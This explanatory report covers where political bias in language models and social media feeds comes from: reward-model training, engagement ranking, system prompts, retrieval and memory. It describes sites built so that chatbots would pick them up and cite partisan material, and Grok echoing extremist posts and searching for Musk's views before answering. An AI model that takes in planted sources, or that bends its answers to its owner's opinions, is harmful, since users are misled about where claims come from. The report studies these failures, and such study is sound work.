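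Qwen's pretraining and post-training are also hard to separate, because Alibaba used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. A company's location can influence both stages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) notes that location affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the rules on what it may say, and that these effects are hard to separate from outside. Some of what looks like a Chinese developer's preference may be compliance with China's content rules, which *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes as an extension of the country's wider online censorship.

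### How raters' preferences reach a model

Post-training often depends on a reward model, which gives each answer a score, *r*. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same request, with a record of which one a rater chose. Training reduces the average of this loss:

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that a rater would choose the first answer. With equal scores, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the prediction is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The formula does not include the rater's reason for choosing an answer, so a preference for clear writing and a preference for one party's arguments have the same effect.

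Suppose two answers about rent control are equally clear and accurate, but one leans left and the other right, and raters choose the left-leaning one 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when σ of the gap between their scores is 0.6, so the left-leaning answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. Post-training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard method, a penalty of strength β limits how much the model changes, and the best possible solution multiplies the odds of the left-leaning answer by e^(gap/β). If the odds start out even and β is 0.1, they become about 58 to 1.

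A 60–40 split among raters then becomes a 98–2 split in the model's answers. Real training may stop short of this, but the same process could help explain why Santurkar and colleagues got near-unanimous survey answers from one post-trained model. Some developers, including Olmo 3's, train directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, but raters' politics can influence the model just as easily.

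### Rewarding truth

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for political lean in reward models. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics, in similar styles and lengths. Three public reward models trained on people's preferences all gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average. The largest model had the biggest gap, but the three models were also trained on different data.

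Raters' opinions could easily explain that, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts, including science questions and claims checked against Wikipedia, and base models of three sizes. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model still favoured the left-wing statements.

The researchers tested two simple explanations for the lean, political content in the facts and writing style. Political content made up about 2% of one set of facts and less than 1% of the others, and the lean appeared even after they removed it. They also trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words, to check whether false statements and right-wing ones shared a stylistic habit, such as using "not" more often. This model showed a similar lean on the set of facts written by language models, but not on the other three.

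As with paired prompts, one side may have better evidence on some topics, such as climate change, and a model trained to recognise truth should then score that side's statements higher. The results partly fit this explanation, since the lean varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model scored right-wing statements higher on taxes, and the truth-trained models also did so on the death penalty. But the truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions, where the dispute is at least as much about values as about facts.

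*Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests two other explanations. Even carefully checked facts may not be fully objective, or the models may have learned in pretraining to associate truth with one side, so that rewarding truth strengthens the association. Another possible cause is the statements themselves, since GPT-3.5 may have written better versions of the left's arguments.

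Researchers could test these explanations separately. If they trained reward models on the same facts with the true and false labels shuffled, any remaining lean couldn't come from learning to prefer truth. They could also have people from each party write their own side's statements, and score claims of fact separately from claims of value. A lean that came from favoring accurate factual claims would be a sign that the reward model works, but a lean on pure questions of value would be much harder to defend.

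### Rewards a developer can read

An ordinary reward model produces one score, so a developer can't easily see whether politics affected it. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a weighted sum of many. The researchers wrote 329 criteria based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its chatbot should behave, and used 89 in their experiments. Two of the criteria measure how far an answer argues for liberal or conservative positions. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the developer can inspect and change the weights.

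The researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, or did the reverse. They then trained three open models on the highest-scoring answers. All three moved in the intended direction, including on political topics left out of the training. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 could reach or pass both ends of the range of political lean among existing models. The training had little effect on how often the models helped with harmful requests.

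Pretraining stayed the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that post-training can determine which way a model leans. Phan and colleagues' consistency training also shifted a model's policy preferences, but by less, because it had a different aim. Neither experiment shows how existing chatbots got their lean, and Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 doesn't either.

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether prejudiced raters could affect the trained models. In a task where the model recommends one of two jobs, they altered some of the preference labels to favour gender stereotypes. With ordinary reward models, the trained models learned the bias in the labels and also began to give more stereotyped film recommendations. With the readable rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations barely changed as the labels became more biased.

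That protection might not extend to politics. It worked for gender because the criteria measure whether a model treats people differently, but not which sex benefits, so the reward model had little means of learning to favour one. The political criteria name the sides, so biased raters could produce a high weight on liberal argument and a low one on conservative argument, or the reverse. The developer could at least see the two weights and set them equal. But bias would be harder to spot if it worked through other criteria, for example if raters judged one side's evidence more strictly.

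### The retraining that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train a model from scratch and vary pretraining and post-training independently. Olmo 3 would be a good starting point because its developers publish the data for both stages. Researchers could prepare three versions of the pretraining text, matched for topic and quality, with ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text of 2 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 2. They would then post-train separate copies of each base model in four ways: with left-wing raters, with right-wing raters, with a balanced panel, and with no political material. Repeating the training of each of the 12 final models with different random starting values would show how much the lean varies by chance.

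Post-training without political content would be the most informative test. If the three base models still leaned in different directions afterward, the pretraining text would be the cause. If all three leaned equally far left, the cause would have to be something else, such as a general preference for cautious or sympathetic answers. If the other models leaned the way their raters did regardless of the pretraining text, post-training would be the stronger influence.

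The researchers would also need a test that works equally well before and after post-training. They could give every model the first half of a newspaper column that hasn't yet taken a side and have supporters of both parties judge the political lean of the completed column. Repeating the test at intervals during training, as Bladon and Bent suggest, would show when the lean appears.

The main obstacle is cost, which is why Waight and colleagues added text to an existing model instead of training new ones. Smaller models would be cheaper, but Fulay and colleagues found that the lean usually grew with model size, so the results might not hold for the models people use. Another option is to vary only Olmo 3's late pretraining, which takes about 10% of the computation. More laboratories could afford this, but it could miss the effect of what the model had already learned during the first 90%.

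## What ranking by engagement does to political content

A language model can pick up a political lean from its training text or from the people who rate its answers. Feed-ranking software is usually designed to show posts that users will react to, whatever the subject. It can still favor one political side if that side's posts draw more of the reactions used in the ranking.

### The ranking formula

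X's documentation for its 2026 code describes the basic procedure. The system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A model based on Grok then estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and the score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

score = *w*(like) × *P*(like) + *w*(repost) × *P*(repost) + *w*(reply) × *P*(reply) + …

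The model estimates each probability, *P*, and the company chooses each weight, *w*. Some reactions count against a post. In Twitter's 2023 code, for example, clicking "not interested" had a large negative weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*.

In an invented example, one post explains a housing bill and another insults the bill's supporters. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1.

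| | Explanation | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 3% |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 1 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 27 | 0.205 | 0.840 |

The insult ranks above the explanation once the weight on replies exceeds 1.6. Twitter's weight seems to have been far higher. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes a data scientist who found that in 2023 a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75.

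Suppose Party A's supporters often argue with Party B's posts, while B's supporters ignore A's. If the formula gives replies a high weight, it will show A's supporters many of B's posts but show B's supporters few of A's. Party B gains an audience because its opponents reply to it. The platform has applied one formula to everyone, which may satisfy people who want a single rule, but the outcome fails any test that requires equal exposure.

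### Training on behaviour the feed has caused

Users' reactions become the data for the next version of the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that users produce when the platform runs that model. Retraining chooses the next settings to fit the data that the current ones produced:

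θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average error on *D*(θ(current))

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model.

Suppose that a user would reply to 1% of insulting posts in a feed that rarely showed any, and that arguing is habit-forming. Each percentage point in the predicted reply rate brings more insults into the feed and raises the real rate by half a point. If the model starts by predicting 1%, the real rate will be 1.5% when the platform retrains the model, then 1.75% at the next retraining, and will settle at 2%. The predictions will then match the logs exactly, so an engineer checking them would find no error, even though half of the replies happen only because of what the feed shows. If each point of prediction raised the real rate by a full point or more, the predictions would keep climbing until something else stopped them.

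*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly affect behaviour, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute. The paper proves that a broad class of continually updated algorithms still reaches a form of stability, however people respond. Stability means that retraining has stopped changing the system, not that users are better off.

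There is some evidence of such a loop on X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared posts in the feeds of 715 American users, collected in September and October 2024, with each user's answers to a survey of values. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with them. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that replies made up 6.8% of interactions but appeared to have an outsized influence on the feed, and that people often replied to posts that clashed with their values.

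The pattern was stronger for Democrats. Ziv Epstein told Gault that X may simply have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to argue with posts they dislike. The second explanation would be a real example of what happened with the invented parties above. The study was observational, so it can't show that replying caused the mismatch. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provides causal evidence for a similar process from controlled experiments, in which rewarding engagement in a personalised ranking increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content.

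### Which parties gained reach on Twitter

The largest study of political amplification came from Twitter. When the company introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. The study measured how many people in each group saw posts by legislators from seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 0% means a post was equally likely to reach a user in either group, and 100% means it was twice as likely to reach a user with the ranked feed.

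In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one. Germany showed no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In Britain, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. Contrary to a common belief about engagement ranking, parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

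When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians one at a time, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each reader once. Suppose two politicians from the same party start with 100 readers each, none of them shared, and ranking doubles both audiences. If they gain different readers, the party's reach goes from 200 to 400. If they gain the same readers, it goes only to 300. The study therefore gives little support to a politician who claims to have been disadvantaged for belonging to a party, and more to a party that complains about its total reach.

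The American news results were less clear. Under one set of ratings of news outlets, strongly right-wing sources gained slightly more than strongly left-wing ones. Under another, strongly left-wing sources gained noticeably less than most other groups, and the other differences were mostly small.

### What users say they want

A ranked feed might be angrier than a chronological one simply because users like angry posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) by asking 806 American Twitter users to judge posts from both kinds of feed. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts from each user's ranked feed and the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. The users judged all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

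The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers typically vary.

| Users' judgement | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents | −0.17 |
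| Wanting to see posts like these | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see political posts like these | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked feed's posts slightly more overall but liked its political posts less. This is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people want from political content in particular. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, but most of the political effects held for both left- and right-leaning users. Milli and colleagues asked about feelings immediately after each post, so their results don't show whether the feelings lasted.

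### Switching the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, recounts that this changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment during the election, which reduced how much Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources. Those users also saw less uncivil content, but the researchers found no effect on polarisation.

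In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching an algorithm off was the wrong test. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also study the effect of switching the algorithm on.

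Those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several current issues than those who stayed on the chronological one. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index combining all these attitudes, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. Party identification and hostility between parties didn't change.

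Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an equally large shift back. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people who tried the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher. The Facebook and Instagram users in 2020 had already spent years with ranked feeds, and their lists of friends and followed accounts may have preserved the effect in the same way.

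However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who accept the default in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The attitude shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The study is therefore stronger evidence of an effect of X's ranking on the minority who chose a chronological feed than of an equal effect on all users.

Gauthier and colleagues also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each of some participants' two feeds.

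| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

The same figures could support opposite complaints, because ranking increased conservative posts much more than liberal ones, but liberal posts were still almost twice as common in the ranked feed. In *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, published on the conservative site NewsBusters, Schneider (2025) accuses X of boosting Democrats in Congress over Republicans. That claim concerns a small set of accounts, so Gauthier and colleagues' averages don't refute it. Testing it would require a comparison with a chronological feed, since a party whose members have more followers will reach more people however the platform ranks posts.

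### Moving hostile posts

Both feeds in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment mixed good and bad political content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, later published in *Science*, changed only the hostile posts. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. After three days without changes, a browser extension spent a week moving these posts down in some users' feeds and adding more of them to others'.

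The researchers asked participants how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In one experiment, showing fewer hostile posts raised ratings by 2.1 points, and in the other, showing more lowered them by 2.5. The plausible range for each effect almost reached zero, so the effects may be tiny, but they were in opposite directions, which is reassuring. Users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though not in a survey after the experiment.

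These results show that hostile posts can affect feelings, but they do not show that ranking by engagement puts those posts in the feed. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking might therefore spread hostility partly by spreading politics in general. However, Milli and colleagues found that ranking made even the political posts in the feed angrier, which suggests a further effect.

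### Audits with automated accounts

Outsiders can also create automated accounts, train them to behave like users with particular interests, and record what a platform shows them. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts controlled by language models. On American politics, their feeds gradually drifted towards videos that opposed their assigned views. The researchers note that earlier audits found TikTok pushing users to the right, and that events in the United States may explain the new pattern.

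An audit of TikTok can easily change the feed it is measuring, because the app plays videos automatically and may count each one as watched. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) avoided this by requesting recommendations from TikTok's servers, recording the first ten videos in each response, and ending the session before any could play.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) discusses a more basic limitation of audits that use automated accounts. A feed may reflect preferences that the system has learned from millions of people, so these audits can't establish amplification without accounting for how users behave. The sources an account follows first also matter. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, automated Twitter accounts that first followed right-wing sources stayed on the right, while those that started on the left drifted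 towards the centre. The ranking, the accounts they encountered, or both could have caused that drift.

### Why the studies disagree

Many of the apparent contradictions disappear once changes in what people see are separated from changes in their attitudes, because a feed can favour one party's posts without changing anyone's mind. Huszár and colleagues measured what people saw, as did the TikTok audits. The 2020 experiments also found large changes in what people saw, but their best-known result is that attitudes stayed the same.

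The studies also differed in which attitudes changed. Gauthier and colleagues shifted opinions about current events but, like the Meta researchers, found no change in hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues changed that hostility with a treatment designed to affect it. People may adjust their view of a criminal investigation fairly quickly but need more direct provocation to feel differently about the other party.

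The comparison feed matters because, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, removing an algorithm after years of use isn't the reverse of introducing it. Results also depend on the platform and the year. X is unusually political, and a company can change its ranking weights at any time, even during an experiment. Huszár and colleagues found a tilt to the right in 2020, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation for such a tilt, though it could have affected the results from 2023.

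Longer exposure doesn't seem to guarantee a larger effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran experiments for six months and found a smaller change in feelings than Piccardi and colleagues found in ten days, though the two studies changed the feeds in different ways.

### The objective and the supply

A chronological feed shows roughly what users supply to one another, and comparing it with a ranked feed shows roughly what ranking adds. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked feed. This increase could arise without a preference for conservatives, because a formula that ignores politics will favour conservative posts if they draw more replies. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties' different strategies on Twitter may explain the gaps they found.

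But the supply of posts also depends on past ranking. Clementson argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread and write more of them, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Even someone with a chronological feed then reads posts written to succeed in a ranked one. Milli and colleagues add that ranked feeds influence whom people follow. For both reasons, comparing the two feeds probably understates the total effect of ranking.

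If Clementson is right, ranking by engagement can have a large effect on public debate even when its effects on individual readers are small. The experiments described here couldn't have detected a change in the supply of political content, because they changed the feeds of only a small share of users, and politicians and activists kept writing for everyone else. The argument, though plausible, is therefore largely untested, and it shouldn't count as evidence that the effect on public debate is large.

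### Reranking and user-chosen feeds

If the ranking objective causes the problem, a platform can change that objective. Stray and colleagues tested five alternatives on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some promoted posts that might appeal across party lines, a form of bridging. Others demoted insults, showed posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, or added reliable news. Taken together, the changes reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

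The benefit was small, and participants reported slightly worse experiences. The commercial effect was also small. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because it would change what people have an incentive to post. Their extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds.

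Demoting hostile posts raises the dispute over labels again. Piccardi and colleagues' eight signs of hostility include opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of politicised facts, but many people would regard refusing to compromise with the other party as an ordinary political opinion. The effects on readers were similar for Democrats and Republicans, but that doesn't show that the classifier treated writers from both parties alike. As with moderation labels, supporters of both parties could check a sample of the classifier's labels.

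Users could make that decision instead of the company. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system in which people set weights on values instead of on likes and replies. The resulting order did not correlate with the order in their engagement-ranked feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from those an ideal feed should prioritise. They also judged the feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives, so buttons for hiding single posts may not give people the control they want.

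However, people may choose to hear less from their opponents. Milli and colleagues reordered the posts they had collected according to how much each user wanted to see them. The reordered feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly fell. When a user rated posts equally and the researchers ranked the less hostile ones higher, hostile content fell greatly without people seeing more from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person, and a platform with thousands to choose from might find more civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

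### Data that would settle the dispute

X's August 2026 code release included the weights on different reactions, Slashdot reports. But according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, the version released in January had replaced hand-written features with a model that learns from users' histories. Outsiders can see from the code how much a reply counts, but they also need the model's predictions to know whose posts it rates as likely to get replies. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* similarly criticized an earlier release for leaving out the training data and the final model.

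The most useful records would list every post the system considered for a sample of users, including those it didn't show, with the predicted reactions, the weights and any later adjustments. Researchers could then rescore the same posts with a lower weight on replies and see whether the tilt shrank. They could also compare left-wing and right-wing posts with the same predicted reactions. If one side still ranked higher, something other than the published formula would be responsible. The records would reveal much about individuals' politics, so researchers would need strict privacy controls.

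To measure lasting effects on readers, a platform would have to assign new users to different feeds at random when they join, before any algorithm has influenced whom they follow. Twitter's 1% group shows that a company can maintain such a comparison for years. To measure the effect on what people post, the platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities that mostly read one another, such as speakers of a small language, and compare their posts with those from similar communities that keep the old ranking.

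## How instructions, sources and memory change a chatbot's answers

A company can change the political tilt of a feed by editing a few ranking weights. It can change a chatbot's tilt almost as easily, without retraining the model, by altering the text the model receives before answering. Besides the user's question, that text can include standing instructions from the developer, passages from web pages and notes on the user's earlier conversations.

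### How a system prompt acts on an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. If *s* is the system prompt, *q* the conversation so far and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on the tokens of the answer, then

*P*(answer | *s*, *q*) = *P*(*a*₁ | *s*, *q*) × *P*(*a*₂ | *s*, *q*, *a*₁) × …

A chatbot uses its system prompt to generate each word, so the prompt can affect every part of an answer on any topic. A new prompt takes effect as soon as the company installs it. Developers also use post-training to teach models to follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it.

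In 2024 OpenAI told The Free Press, an American news site, that it had instructed ChatGPT not to express preferences about political candidates or issues, even when users asked for them. With a less specific instruction, such as to be "balanced", a chatbot's answers depend far more on tendencies the model picked up in training. Even so, Phan and colleagues found that instructions alone can have a measurable effect when they gave Anthropic's guidance on even-handedness to Claude.

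### Grok's instructions in 2025

The best-documented system prompt changes are those to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In February 2025, users reading Grok 3's displayed reasoning found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI removed it, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without approval. The instruction removed evidence rather than stating a conclusion, which makes it harder for a reader to notice.

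On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person or quote the instruction. Users noticed because the replies were out of place. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, they might have taken the answers for Grok's ordinary output.

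xAI then started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so outsiders could read the next big change. In early July the company told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Musk had complained in June that Grok was parroting legacy media. For someone who thinks a model has absorbed a left-wing slant from its training text, such an instruction is a correction.

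On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness from Grok's published prompt. On July 12, however, it blamed an update to code outside the language model, which it said had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. These included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, they led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. If so, Grok received instructions that were not in the published prompt, and nobody outside the company could have predicted the failure from that prompt.

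Grok 4, released that same week, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about contested issues. xAI said that when the model was asked for its opinion, it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to align with them. The company added an instruction that answers should come from Grok's "independent analysis". Searching for one person's opinions was enough to slant the answers, even without a biased instruction.

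*The New York Times* tested versions of Grok on 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Evidently, a short instruction about tone or sources can move answers to different questions in different directions.

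### How a search step passes on a slant

When a question needs current information, the chatbot's software usually turns it into search queries, retrieves a list of pages and copies passages from a few of them into the model's input. The model then writes a summary with links. Pages whose wording closely matches the question are more likely to be used, and a site that blocks the company's crawler may be left out. The summary can therefore draw on a tiny site with a page titled "Where does the candidate stand on housing?" instead of a newspaper that covered the subject better.

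An accurate summary of one-sided pages is still one-sided. Suppose that 40 equally relevant pages discuss a Senate race, 30 written by one party's allies and 10 by the other's, and that the software picks four at random for each answer. All four pages will come from the first party's allies in about 30% of answers, and from the second party's allies in about 0.2%. The side that publishes more will supply most of the material, even though the software picks pages without regard to party.

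NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Its analysts published the audit in *Politico* on September 25, 2026. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer labelled a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

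| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so the gap between Claude and Gemini is only two answers and could easily be due to chance. NewsGuard also built the test around sites it already knew about, so 48.2% isn't an estimate for election questions in general.

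Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. That is a clear bias against the right by a standard of equal exposure. But NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so applying the same rule to every page could have produced the gap, as in the invented Senate race. The missing labels are a problem by either standard. In Alaska, the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind *The Alaska Navigator* and American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent*, but voters couldn't learn this from the sites' names.

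NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Novaknown points out that *Politico* didn't replicate the audit. Anyone who has the chatbots' answers can count the links, so the company's interest matters most in deciding which prompts to use and which sites to count as partisan.

### Sites built for chatbots to read

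In October 2026, NPR reported on a network of websites that seemed designed for this kind of search (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). The sites, whose origin was unknown, were targeting important House races and turning up in ChatGPT's answers. One of them, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running in Michigan. When NPR asked which candidates in the district cared about affordability, ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* and put McCann first for having the "most detailed published affordability plan".

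Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes how the sites tried to attract chatbots. They explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, published many articles as questions and answers, and listed their articles in a plain-text file meant for language models. All 37 sites in the wider network went up on September 15, and all but one had been registered within eight minutes. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee and one of the candidates the sites promoted denied involvement.

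NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, and 19 of the answers cited the network. Gemini never cited it, though it declined to answer seven questions. NPR asked each question once but later repeated one five times, and ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time. It described McCann's plan as the "most detailed" in some of those answers but not in others. Adam Johnson's ballot session in West Virginia had a similar imbalance because ChatGPT found more material on one candidate than on the other. In Michigan, though, an unknown operator had manufactured the material. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can make their own judgements, but they can do that only if they can tell what the sources are.

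A site can also gain this kind of influence openly. Ben Torres Ezrick used teams of AI agents to build the Ballot Brief, a site with profiles of thousands of candidates, and wanted chatbots to read it. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofit groups but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests, according to the passage quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). That title refers to Ezrick's politics, which aren't evidence that the profiles are slanted. The chatbots' dependence on his site is still worrying, because one person's errors or preferences could reach the users of several competing products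 at once.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots and found that wrong information often came from sites that also appeared to be AI-made. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnered with trusted suppliers of election information, but their chatbots still made serious mistakes. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study of four chatbots by the company Forum AI, in which 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection and nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers therefore seem to have failed without containing a factual error, so the 90% figure depends heavily on how Forum AI defined bias and good sourcing.

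Foreign governments exploit the same weakness. Lawfare describes state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media and tailor their pages to search engines, often to get false claims into AI answers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that in October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas.

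Ordinary search isn't obviously better, though. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test conducted with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines and cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates. The comparison is rough, because a chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or left a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page was false. The stricter standard for chatbots should have favoured the search engines, which makes the chatbots' lower failure rate more impressive.

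### What memory adds

Memory adds notes about a user to the text the model reads. ChatGPT builds these notes from earlier conversations, even when the user hasn't asked it to remember anything. A study of 2,050 memory entries found that the AI had initiated most of them, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026).

There was already reason to expect a political effect. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that chatbots asked about the 2024 election were "sensitive to steering". But typing a few facts about an imaginary voter doesn't reproduce months of someone's real conversations.

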